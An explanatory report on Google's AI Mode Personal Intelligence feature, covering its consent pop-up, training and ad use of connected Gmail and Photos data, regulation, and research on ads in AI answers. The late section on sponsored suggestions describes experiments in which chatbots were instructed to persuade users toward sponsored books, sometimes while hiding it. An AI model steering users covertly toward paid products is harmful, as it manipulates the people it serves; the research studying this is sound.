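The report is based on Sachin Patel's screenshot, so it is unclear whether the pop-up is a small test or something Google shows to most eligible users. The phrase "connecting more of your Google apps" might mean Google aimed the pop-up at people who had already connected one, or it might just be general marketing language.

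Schwartz thought the pop-up was "a bit extreme" but noted that Google had done similar things before. In the summer of 2025, people who follow Google's results shared several pop-ups promoting AI Mode itself, according to Search Engine Roundtable. At least one had a "Not interested" option. In January, months before the November pop-up, Google also said it would invite subscribers to try Personal Intelligence inside AI Mode.

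Users are promised control, and they can switch off the connection at any time. They have less control over information that Google has already taken from the connected app.

### What happens to connected data

When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it said AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library" and that it trains on limited information, such as prompts and the model's responses. According to the help page, Google also trains its generative AI models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences it draws from a person's emails, files and photos to answer a question.

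For the Chicago trip, the training data could include the question, the summary of the hotel booking and the recommended restaurants. Google says that if an email is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". A hotel confirmation could easily be both. So Google may train on the full text of some emails, even though it doesn't train on whole inboxes.

Human reviewers see some of this material too. They check whether AI Mode's responses were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones. A reviewer of the Chicago answer might read the summary of the booking, or the booking email itself if Google used it as the summary. Reviewers don't normally see the pictures in a person's Photos library, but they can see summaries of them and inferences from them. Google makes exceptions for abuse or harm and for feedback users submit.

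Google says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training, and separates the material from the user's account before outside reviewers see it. Neither step guarantees anonymity, since a few travel details can be enough to identify someone. Google advises people not to connect apps that contain confidential information they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", which, taken literally, would rule out most people's email.

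These terms seem to have remained in place as Google added more apps. In the AI-assisted article *AI Mode Personal Intelligence*, Chen (2026) found similar statements about training and human review on Google's help pages on November 23. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google's privacy policy has also allowed the company to use connected data to personalize ads since October.

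Google says that when Search Services History is off, it doesn't use a person's future activity to train its generative AI models unless they submit feedback. But Personal Intelligence requires that history to be on, so there seems to be no way to use the feature while keeping the resulting summaries out of training.

### How to turn it off

To disconnect an app, a user opens their Google Account and goes to "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings", then "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services". Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", they select "Connected Content Apps" and disconnect Google Photos or Google Workspace, which covers Gmail. Shah (2026) notes in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that this leaves any separate connection to the Gemini app in place.

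Disconnecting stops new access but doesn't delete what Google has already saved. If AI Mode has summarized the hotel booking, that summary can stay in Search Services History after the person disconnects Gmail, and even after they delete the original email. Google can still use it for training. To remove the summary, the person has to delete it from that history.

| Action | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
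|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an app | Search services lose access to that app | Information already in Search Services History |
| Delete the original email or photo | The item leaves Gmail or Photos | Information already in Search Services History |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Search services stop tailoring results to the person's interests and past activity | Saved history, and the use of location, language and recent searches |
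| Turn off Search Services History | Google stops saving new activity there | Past activity, unless the person also deletes it |
| Delete Search Services History | Google removes the saved activity | The app connections, which can supply new information |

Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* describes the effects of turning off Personalized Recommendations. To undo the Chicago example completely, a person would need to disconnect both apps and delete the relevant history. Even that probably wouldn't reverse any training Google had already done, because developers can't easily remove one example from a trained model.

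Google also plans to add a "Personalization" icon below tailored responses. It will show what personal context AI Mode used, and users will be able to correct that context, for example by saying that they are no longer vegetarian. This could help people notice when AI Mode has used an email they didn't expect it to use. Google said on November 23 that the icon was coming "soon".

### Experiments on consent prompts

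No published experiment seems to have tested this pop-up. But several studies have varied features it shares with other requests for data or consent, and measured how people responded.

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) reports an experiment in which the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a data protection plan to nearly 2,000 American adults at the end of a survey. Among participants who could simply accept or decline, 11.3% took the plan. Others had to choose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and refusing took more screens; 25.8% of them accepted. A third group faced still more obstacles, and 41.9% accepted.

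The second group's version is the closest to Google's pop-up, because its main button also prompted people to continue. But that version also included a recommendation and extra steps for refusing, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the button's wording. Google's pop-up would resemble it more closely if declining took several steps, but Schwartz's report doesn't establish whether it does.

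Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of a refusal button separately in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). They showed 40 people different cookie notices, which ask permission to store small files that websites often use to track visitors. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first screen had no button for refusing, and fell by 8 to 20 points when it offered more detailed choices.

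They also compared notices that blocked the page with banners that left it usable and found no effect on consent. This is some evidence that interrupting people with a pop-up doesn't by itself get more of them to agree, but with only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The blue button may matter more. Utz and colleagues' *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More visitors accepted cookies when the notice made the accept button stand out. Defaults also had a large effect. When visitors had to select each category or company themselves, fewer than one in 1,000 agreed to everything. Google leaves its apps disconnected by default, which should reduce the number of people who connect them without thinking.

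Tan and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users about app requests for data such as their location or photos. People were significantly more likely to approve a request that explained what the access was for. The pop-up's explanation is that connecting apps will make Search "uniquely yours". An explanation can help people decide, but this one covers only the benefit to the user.

The evidence on timing is less direct. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid and colleagues showed people a privacy notice and then asked them personal questions. People revealed less when the notice described a greater privacy risk, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions removed the effect. With Personal Intelligence, months could pass between when someone connects Gmail and when a search uses a sensitive email. Even a clear warning at the start might have little effect by then, which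 is a good argument for the planned icon below each tailored answer.

These percentages don't predict how many people will accept Google's offer. Cookie notices come from many websites that visitors may barely know, and agreeing usually brings no obvious benefit, whereas Google already stores the person's email and Personal Intelligence can visibly improve an answer. The experiments are better evidence that design affects consent than of how large the effect would be here. Even a small effect would matter at Google's scale. If 100 million people saw the pop-up and its design raised acceptance by two percentage points, two million more people would connect their apps.

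### Whether the pop-up is fair

There is a good case for showing the pop-up. Personal Intelligence is optional, AI Mode works without it, and many people would never find a setting several menus deep. Someone planning a trip may be glad not to copy out hotel details that Google already has. Companies routinely advertise new features inside their own products, and nobody expects a short invitation to contain a full privacy policy.

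The main argument against Personal Intelligence is that its benefits are much easier to see than its drawbacks. The pop-up appears automatically, but users may have to look for a help page to learn about training and human review. Opting out is also harder than the promise of control suggests, since disconnecting an app doesn't delete the data Google has saved from it. And Google has a commercial interest in the user's choice, because knowing where someone is staying or which brands they buy could make an ad more valuable.

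How serious this is depends largely on the screens after "Continue". If Google explains training, human review and ads there, before the user connects anything, the pop-up is an ordinary advertisement for a useful feature. If it leaves this to a help page, many people will connect their email without knowing what they have agreed to. Google could remove the doubt by stating on the first screen that it may train AI on parts of a person's emails, let reviewers read some of them and use them to choose ads, which would take about as much space as the promise that the user is in control.

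## How connected email and photos can affect ads

From 2017, Google told people that it did not use their email to choose ads. Since October 16, 2026, its privacy policy has allowed it to do so for people who connect Gmail, Photos or Drive to Search, though Google says the ads are not based "directly" on anyone's inbox or photo library. The protection this offers depends on what happens between Search reading an email and Google showing an ad.

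### How the promise changed

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it funded the service with ads based on the content of people's messages. Lawsuits and complaints followed. In 2017, Google announced that "Gmail content will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization", as TechRadar's *Google promises to stop scanning your inbox to serve up ads* reported. Gmail still carried ads, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity. Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* quotes a broader 2021 statement by Google executive Jen Fitzpatrick that the company never used what people stored in Gmail, Photos or Drive for ads.

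Personal Intelligence gave Google a new reason to read that material. In March 2026, Google said that people who connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode for now, but that it expected to show them ads later. Around mid-2026, a reporter asked whether Google was using connected data to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary search. A spokesperson replied, "That's not the case today," according to Fast Company's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*.

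Until October, the privacy policy ruled out "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". The new version keeps that sentence but adds an exception for people who "choose to make data from these services available" to another Google service that has personalized ads.

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based community site anoni.net, describes two further changes. In a new passage, Google says that people can give Search or the Gemini app access to their Gmail, Photos and Drive data, and that Search may use some of it to personalize content, including ads. Google has also added "personalized content from Google services" to its description of what ads are based on, which previously referred to people's "interests and activity". The added phrase is broad enough to cover an AI Mode answer based on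 someone's hotel booking.

Sood, who first reported the new wording, called it a clarification, but it looks more like a real change, since Google had said only months earlier that it wasn't using connected data for ads. By late October, Google had also begun testing ads in AI Mode for people with Personal Intelligence turned on, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026).

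Some of Google's other pages are harder to follow than the policy. The *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* opens with "Your personal data in Google Photos is never used for ads." The exception for people who connect Photos to Search appears much further down. In April, the help page on connecting apps had answers about AI training and human review but none about ads. Google had added one by November 1.

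### From a hotel booking to an ad

The policy includes an example similar to the Chicago trip. A person asks Search about a hotel they recently booked, and Search uses details from an email to suggest things to do nearby. Google's example ends there. The table below uses invented details to extend it to an ad.

| Step | Invented example | What Google has documented |
|---|---|---|
| Search reads the email | It finds a booking for a riverside hotel in Chicago | Search can look for a hotel reservation in connected email |
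| Search derives information | "Riverside hotel, June 12 to 15, two adults, one child" | Search produces summaries, excerpts and inferences |
| AI Mode answers | It recommends a river cruise | Search may suggest things to do near the hotel |
| An ad appears | A cruise company's ad runs below the answer | Google may use the derived information to show ads |
| The person clicks | The cruise company pays for the click | Advertisers get no access to the inbox |

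Google has documented that each kind of step from an email to an ad can happen, but it has not documented a complete case. No one outside Google appears to have traced an AI Mode ad back to a particular email or photo.

The booking could influence the cruise ad by changing the answer. Digital Trends, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026), explained that personalized ads depend on the subject of the question and the answer, so an inbox that affects the answer also affects the ads. Google's ad system wouldn't need access to the summary of the booking. It could match a cruise ad to a paragraph about cruises, just as it could if the person had typed the hotel's name.

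Google could also give the summary to the ad system. It now says on the help page that the summaries, excerpts and inferences "may be used to show you ads". The ads could then reflect details that the answer left out. For example, AI Mode might not mention the child, but Google could still favor a cruise company that sells family tickets.

Connected email and photos could also affect ads later. Before the policy changed, Fast Company pointed out that AI Mode's responses go into Search Services History, which Google uses to personalize ads. A river cruise that AI Mode recommends in May could therefore affect the ads the person sees in June, possibly in a different Google service.

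Google hasn't said which of these methods it uses. To help distinguish them, a researcher could connect Gmail on one test account, then type the same hotel and dates into the question on a second account without the connection. If both accounts got similar ads, the email would mainly have saved the user some typing. If only the connected account got ads for families, Google would probably be using more of the email than the answer needed.

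Photos can reveal details that users have never written down. Google Photos can guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often in a library, and users can add names and family relationships. Google says that when someone connects Photos to another service, that service's policies apply to the pictures and to "related insights", so Search may receive some of these guesses along with the photos. If Search inferred from the pictures that someone had a toddler and a dog, it could recommend a hotel that welcomes both, and Google could show ads for similar hotels.

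### What the data could be worth

Email is especially useful to advertisers because it contains travel plans, purchases, subscriptions and family events. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company that these often predict people's behavior better than their browsing does. The article also describes a demonstration of Spark, a Google AI agent, by David Pierce of The Verge. With access to Pierce's Gmail, Spark worked out his wife's dietary preferences, their two children's exact ages and the whole family's names. The demonstration indicates how much Google's models can learn from an ordinary inbox, though it did not involve ads.

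Knowing more about users doesn't always earn Google more money. Suppose 1,000 people ask AI Mode what to do on their next trip, without naming the city. Half are going to Chicago and half to Boston, and one cruise company in each city bids $3 a click for a single ad slot. If Google doesn't know where people are going, half of them see an ad for the wrong city, and 2% of the 1,000 click. Under the textbook auction rule, the two companies tie and the winner pays $3 a click, so Google earns $60 from 20 clicks.

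If Google finds the destination in each person's email, everyone sees a cruise in the right city and 4% click. But each company is now the only bidder for its customers, so it pays only the minimum price per click. If that price is $1, Google earns $40 from 40 clicks. If each city had a second cruise company also bidding $3, Google would earn $120. Connected data is therefore likely to be most valuable to Google where several companies want the same customer, or where Google sets a high minimum price.

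This gives Google a plausible commercial reason to want more connected accounts, but no evidence has emerged that it introduced the November pop-up to improve ad targeting. The timing fits that motive, since the pop-up appeared three weeks after the new policy took effect. However, Google had promoted Personal Intelligence with pop-ups in the Gemini app months earlier, when it said it wasn't using the data for ads. Google would also want people to try a feature that makes AI Mode more useful and gives them a reason not to switch to ChatGPT.

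### What "directly" leaves open

Google's main assurance is that it won't base ads directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. The most natural reading is that Google won't go back to scanning messages to choose ads, as it did before 2017. The assurance also seems to rule out letting the cruise company target everyone whose inbox contains a Chicago hotel booking.

The assurance doesn't cover information that Search derives from an email. A summary such as "traveling to Chicago in June" is fairly clearly different from the long message it came from, but a summary of a short email may repeat the whole text. Google could then use the full text for ads and still describe it as derived information. It hasn't said whether it excludes such cases.

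It is also unclear whether a person has to ask a question first. Google says Search may use summaries and inferences when people "interact with Search", and most of its examples begin with a question in AI Mode. But connecting an app once also gives access to it to Discover, the feed of recommended articles in the Google app, which people can scroll through without asking anything.

Google says advertisers don't get access to the inbox or photos. The cruise company pays to reach people interested in cruises, and Google decides who they are. The company may still learn a little from a click, because someone who clicks on an ad for family tickets probably has children. Google also gives advertisers an approximate version of what people searched for, and it doesn't seem to have said whether details from connected apps can influence the wording of that version.

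The company also says it doesn't personalize ads using sensitive categories such as health, race, religion or sexual orientation. This protects people only if Google recognizes the sensitive information. A confirmation for a month-long stay at a hotel beside a cancer hospital may not mention health, but it could suggest that someone is being treated there. Google might still treat an ad for long-stay apartments nearby as an ordinary travel ad.

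Google's *Your ads, your choice* lists pregnancy and parenting, along with alcohol, dating, gambling and weight loss, as topics people can ask to see less often in ads. Google leaves users to limit ads about pregnancy, though someone who considers pregnancy a health matter might expect Google to exclude it automatically.

### The criticism and Google's reply

Much of the criticism concerns how people were supposed to learn how their email might be linked to ads. Before the policy changed, Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company" to find out. The October policy does explain this, but people have to read the policy to learn it.

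Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, calls the new wording vague, "probably on purpose", and argues that Google pushes its AI features so hard that people could easily share something without noticing. Shah finds Personal Intelligence useful but thinks most people would have refused the ad clause if Google had asked separately. Google could test this by offering separate switches for answers and ads.

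In a statement that Ars Technica published on October 23, Google responded that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. It said ads would continue to reflect the person's query and interests and the context of the response, and would not be based directly on their inbox or photo library. A spokesperson also told Ars Technica that Google wasn't scanning whole inboxes to build advertising profiles.

Google has a reasonable case for its position. A person who asks for restaurants near their hotel has invited Search to use the booking, and an ad for a nearby restaurant is more useful to them than one for a restaurant across town. The ad may reveal nothing that the answer hasn't already used. If AI Mode will have ads anyway, irrelevant ones aren't obviously better for the reader.

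That argument is strongest for someone who connects Gmail today after reading the help page. It is much weaker for people who connected between January and mid-October, when the policy still ruled out these ads. They opted in, but Google has since changed what it can do with their data. They may now see ads based on their email and photos, according to The Verge, as cited in the anoni.net article. Google doesn't appear to have asked them to choose again.

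### Keeping tailored answers without tailored ads

Reports disagree on whether people can use Personal Intelligence without getting personalized ads. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, wrote that people can't opt out "with disabling Personal Intelligence", evidently meaning "without". But TechSpot reports that people can turn off personalized ads across their Google account in My Ad Center, and that connected apps can continue to feed the AI features.

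Both may be partly right. Turning off personalized ads should stop Google from using the summary of the hotel booking to choose ads. But Google may still match ads to the answer, which AI Mode has already tailored to the booking. The person could still get the cruise ad because AI Mode recommended a cruise. This is presumably why Ars Technica advised anyone who wants certainty to turn off Personal Intelligence.

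| Choice | Tailored answers in AI Mode | Effect on ads | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off personalized ads | Continue | Ads may still follow the tailored answer | Less relevant ads on other Google services |
| Disconnect Gmail and Photos from Search | Stop using new email and photos | Google can still use information it has saved | Other Search services, such as Maps and Flights, lose access too |
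| Disconnect the apps and delete Search Services History | Stop using email, photos and the deleted history | Google should have no saved summaries left to use | The person loses their record of past searches |
| Connect the apps only to the Gemini app | Not available, but Gemini can give them | Google doesn't use this Gemini data for ads, according to Shah | The person has to leave Search to get them |

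When people disconnect an app, Google warns them that it can still use the saved information for ads, Shah reports.

For now, the Gemini app seems to come closest to offering tailored answers without tailored ads. This could change, because Google plans to let people connect Gemini to AI Mode. Search could then read Gemini conversations, and it is unclear what would happen to any email details in them. For help with only one trip, it is simpler to leave Gmail unconnected and type the hotel's name into the question.

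### Consent in Europe

The United Kingdom could be the first place where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters for AI Mode ads, because it has kept its own version of the law and is due to get the ads by the end of the year.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. If that basis is consent, it must be specific, informed and freely given. Permission to use an email for restaurant advice isn't automatically permission to use it for ads. In 2019, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because the company bundled consent to personalized ads with consent to other uses of people's data. A single "connect" button that covered answers, AI training and ads could face the same objection.

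The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences might be. Google could argue that a restaurant ad is closely related to a question about restaurants. A critic could answer that people use email to communicate, and that Google told those who connected it before October that it wouldn't affect their ads. If Google originally relied on these users' consent, it would generally need new consent for the new purpose.

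Inboxes and photo libraries also contain information about other people. A user who agrees to let Google use their own data can't consent for a friend who emailed them about a divorce, so Google would need a different legal basis to use the friend's data.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also bars Google, as one of the very large companies it calls gatekeepers, from combining personal data from Search with data from its other services unless Google offers the person a specific choice and the person gives consent that meets the GDPR's standard. The European Commission did not list Gmail as a gatekeeper service, but the rule still covers combining Gmail data with Search data because Search is listed.

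Under the Digital Markets Act, if someone refuses or withdraws consent, the company may not ask again for the same purpose more than once a year, so Google couldn't keep showing them the pop-up. The service for people who refuse should also be no worse, except where the missing data itself makes it worse. AI Mode needs to know about a hotel booking to recommend restaurants near the hotel, but it doesn't need to use the booking for ads. That would give Europeans a good argument for a separate choice about ads. In 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making people either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let it combine their data for ads.

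### Changing a privacy promise in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company's treatment of personal data is unfair or deceptive, which includes breaking its own privacy promises. In a 2004 case, the FTC objected that Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, had changed its privacy policy and rented out customer data it had collected while promising not to share it. The company settled. In 2024, FTC staff warned that quietly rewriting a policy to permit new uses of data, such as AI training, could also be unfair or deceptive.

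Under the FTC's approach, it matters when Google obtained the data and what it had promised at the time. Someone who connects Gmail now does so under the new policy, so the main question is whether Google explained the ads clearly enough. A summary that Search saved in May is closer to the Gateway case, because Google made it when the policy ruled out such ads. Google hasn't said whether it uses summaries from before October 16 for ads.

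Google is also subject to a 20-year FTC order from 2011, which settled complaints about Buzz, a social network it had built into Gmail. The order prohibits Google from misrepresenting how it uses personal information and requires express consent before certain new sharing with other companies. The consent requirement probably doesn't cover the October change, since Google says advertisers get no access to the data. The ban on misrepresentation could matter more, because the FTC could ask whether Google misleads people by putting "never used for ads" at the top of the Photos page and the exception much later.

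In a submission published by the UK government, Google's competitor Oracle argued that an earlier change to Google's privacy policy might have violated the order, partly because it moved "from an opt-in to an opt-out consent model". The October change is easier to defend on that point because people still have to connect the apps themselves.

The rules may also matter in Asia. As of November 1, people in Malaysia and Singapore could connect their apps to Search, and Google had just announced AI Mode ads for both countries. Taiwan, where people can also connect their apps, requires companies to stop using a person's data for marketing once that person objects. It is unclear how this requirement would apply to an ad that merely follows a tailored answer.

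*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* found no public response to the change from data protection authorities or advocacy groups as of November 1, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Regulators often take months or years to act on a complaint, so seven weeks of silence is little evidence that they consider the change lawful.

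## Whether people notice ads in AI answers and are swayed by them

An ad's effect depends partly on whether the reader recognizes it as an ad. It can appear in a labeled block below an AI answer, as a labeled item inside the answer, or as an unlabeled recommendation in the assistant's own sentences. Observers have seen both kinds of labeled ad in AI Mode. The text ads that Patel found in September looked like part of the answer, but they too had a "Sponsored" label. There seem to be no confirmed cases of AI Mode including unlabeled paid recommendations in an answer.

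Much of the research is about promotion written into the answer itself, often by a chatbot instructed to persuade. These experiments show what the technology can do, but they are weak evidence about how people respond to four labeled ads under an answer.

### Whether people recognize the ads

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on ads in chatbot replies. In it, 179 people in the US used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got replies without ads. For others, the chatbot inferred their interests from the conversation and worked matching products into its replies, either with no label or with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right.

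Between 67% and 88% of the people who got ads, depending on the version, noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those who had a link to learn more said they didn't notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them.

Only 58 people in Tang and colleagues' study had the link, and it was in a corner of the reply, away from the product. AI Mode's label is easier to connect with the ads because it heads the block. People's memories of labels are also unreliable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in which 29.5% of those who had seen no "AI" label later said they had seen one. Some of the people who reported noticing Tang and colleagues' link may have been wrong too.

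*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) is the closest test of Google's own format. The study showed 303 people AI Overviews with an ad in one of four positions, with or without a disclosure. People were less likely to recognize ads inside the overview, even with the disclosure, and lower recognition predicted a stronger intention to buy.

This is a good reason to treat an ad inside an answer differently from one below it. The link between recognizing an ad and buying is less certain, because Liao and colleagues randomized the ad's position and disclosure but couldn't randomize who recognized it. People who like a product might be less likely to see it as an ad. The experiment also had only about 38 people in each of its eight versions, too few to measure small differences between positions reliably.

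People can look at an ad without being swayed by it. Edmonds (2026) analyzed eye movements and clicks from 2,776 searches on real Google results pages in *AllSERP*. People looked at 99.7% of the ad carousels at the top of the page, but only 10% of clicks were on them.

An ad block below a long AI Mode answer probably gets fewer looks than those carousels. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) found that the top left of a results page still attracts the most attention, and that people engage more with AI-written content than with the links. This suggests that an ad would be most visible inside the answer, where Liao and colleagues found that people recognize ads less often.

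### Whether sponsored suggestions change choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested directly what people chose. They asked 2,012 US e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the one they picked. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality.

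Some participants used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to an assistant that recommended books in a carousel, with the sponsored one first. In some versions the assistant described every book neutrally, and in others it had instructions to steer people toward the sponsored one.

| Version | Disclosure | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
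| Search page | None | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | None | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | None | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion | Label and advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, persuasion with instructions to hide it | None | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues measured detection accuracy by asking participants which books the system had favored and calculating what share of their answers were correct. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

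People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People using the neutral chat did so somewhat more often, but the difference between the neutral chat and the search page was small enough to be chance. The large effect came from instructing the AI to persuade, and it was similar for all five models in the study, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

This supports the main concern in Tang and colleagues' early study, that people often miss promotion in a chatbot's own words, with a much larger sample and a choice that participants thought was real. However, moving sponsored products from a search page into a conversation had little effect on its own.

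The neutral chat is the closest of the five versions to a paid product inside an AI Mode list, but the match is loose because the sponsored books had no label and always came first. None of the versions had a labeled block below a finished answer. The experiment therefore doesn't directly estimate how much the ads in Patel's screenshot would change what people buy, but it is a reason to expect a much smaller effect than the 61% figure might suggest.

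The assistants praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues didn't randomize these tactics, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. Google says that ads don't influence the substance of AI Mode's answers, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers*. If so, advertisers can't pay AI Mode to use what may be the most effective tactic, playing down competitors' products.

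Early results from ChatGPT, which puts labeled ads below its replies, also suggest a modest effect. A few advertisers reported that people clicked on about 0.91% of the ads they saw, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. The sample is small and the products and audiences may differ, so this isn't a fair test of the format. Ads can also influence people who don't click, for example by making a brand familiar.

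Ads might sway people less outside the experiment, because e-books are cheap and the participants weren't spending their own money. A person choosing a $2,000 phone would probably look further than one carousel. But real ads could also be more persuasive than those in the experiment, because Google tries to match them to the person's question, while Salvi and colleagues picked sponsored books at random.

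### How much labels help

In the book experiment, people who got a label and a warning chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who got the same persuasion without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also collected the two groups' data in separate studies a few weeks apart. The evidence is stronger that the label and warning left most of the persuasion intact, since people who got them still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people in the neutral chat.

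Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't realize that the assistant's arguments were part of the promotion. A different kind of disclosure might therefore work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared a label identifying the chatbot as an AI with a notice that it intended to persuade, and found that the notice reduced persuasion. Of those who got the notice, 79.1% remembered it.

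A "Sponsored" label is clearest when the advertiser wrote everything beneath it. In a HubSpot ad, for example, the reader knows that HubSpot paid for the claims and can discount them. When the assistant also describes the product, the label doesn't make clear whether the advertiser or the assistant is recommending it.

The best position for an ad also depends on whether it has a label. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on 258 conversations. People compared pairs of answers with the same ad in different places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Ai and colleagues used these choices to score each position, with the four scores adding up to 1.

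| Position of the ad | Overall preference, labeled | Overall preference, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

The ratio of two positions' scores gives the odds that people prefer one to the other. For labeled ads, placement after the answer scores 0.364 and placement late in the answer scores 0.252, so about 59% of people would prefer the ad after the answer, leaving out ties. Without a label, about 56% would prefer the ad late in the answer.

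Labeled ads after the answer also did best when people had to choose which ad they would be more likely to click. This suggests a block below the answer could suit both readers and advertisers. But people who have to compare two ads will look at both, while someone using AI Mode may leave before reaching an ad at the end. Google can measure real clicks in both positions, so its use of ads inside answers may reflect results that a forced choice can't show.

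Ai and colleagues also asked eight AI models to make the same judgments. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers swapped places, and most of the models preferred ads at the end, whether or not the ads were labeled. A company that tested its ad layouts only on AI models could therefore misjudge what people want.

### The sentence that introduces the ads

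The sentence above the four ads in Patel's screenshot is hard to place among these designs because it is inside the labeled block but reads like a continuation of the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes a similar feature in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an "ad voice" that explains how the ads below a reply relate to the conversation.

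The sentence favored no particular company, so it lacked almost everything that made the assistants in the book experiment persuasive. Its most likely effect is to make looking at the ads feel like the next step after reading the answer, which could raise clicks across the whole block.

AI explainers, in which Google's AI describes an advertised product, are closer to the persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested. When their assistants tried to persuade, they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. An explainer could create a similar imbalance even if every word is accurate, because it adds a description of the advertised product and a reason to choose it.

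No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of Google's ad explainers. A direct test would show people the same labeled ads with no introduction, a generic sentence or an explainer, and compare what they click on and who they think wrote the text. Google's research found that explainers increase trust in the product, which suggests that the wording matters commercially, but it doesn't establish whether people understand that Google, not the advertiser, wrote the explainers.

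### Whether ads reduce trust

Tang and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when its replies contained unlabeled ads than when they contained none. When the ads carried a "Sponsored" link, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive, so a company that cared only about ratings would have a reason to omit the label. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, by two of the researchers (Tang and Shin, 2026), puts the loss in performance from including ads at 3% to 4% on many tasks.

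Salvi and colleagues measured something closer to regret by letting participants swap their book for $1, then revealing which books were sponsored and offering the swap again. After the reveal, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the versions with persuasion, by 3.2 points after the neutral chat, and hardly at all after the search page. About a third of participants had kept their book before the reveal, so a five-point drop means roughly one in seven of those people gave it up.

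The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout. They may have reacted to being told that the study was about manipulation, a much stronger message than a "Sponsored" label conveys. AI Mode users could react the same way if they learn how Google's ads work from a news story rather than from the ads themselves.

Surveys suggest widespread distrust of ads in AI answers. In an Ipsos poll, 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, Search Engine Journal reported. The poll covered 1,085 people in January 2026, according to eMarketer's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. In a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in AI responses unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

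People may act quite differently. OpenAI said in a March update to *ChatGPT‑ում գովազդների թեստավորում* (2026), a post about its ad tests, that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It didn't publish the figures or explain how it measured trust, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) provides stronger evidence from four experiments. Free users preferred a full-featured AI service with ads, and the ads didn't reduce how much they searched with it. Whether the ads were text, images or video made no significant difference, and longer ads led to more searching than shorter ones.

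These results are compatible because people can dislike ads in AI answers, trust the answers a little less and still use a free product that is good enough. The number of searches may therefore be a poor warning sign for Google, since trust could fall well before people leave.

Ads can also make people suspicious of answers that contain none. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users who believed they had seen paid placements in its responses. Clear labels help here too by giving readers a reason to believe that everything else is unpaid, but only if readers trust the company to label every ad.

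### Repeated and personalized ads

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but someone might use AI Mode every day for years. Repeated exposure could make the ads more effective, or people could learn to recognize and ignore them.

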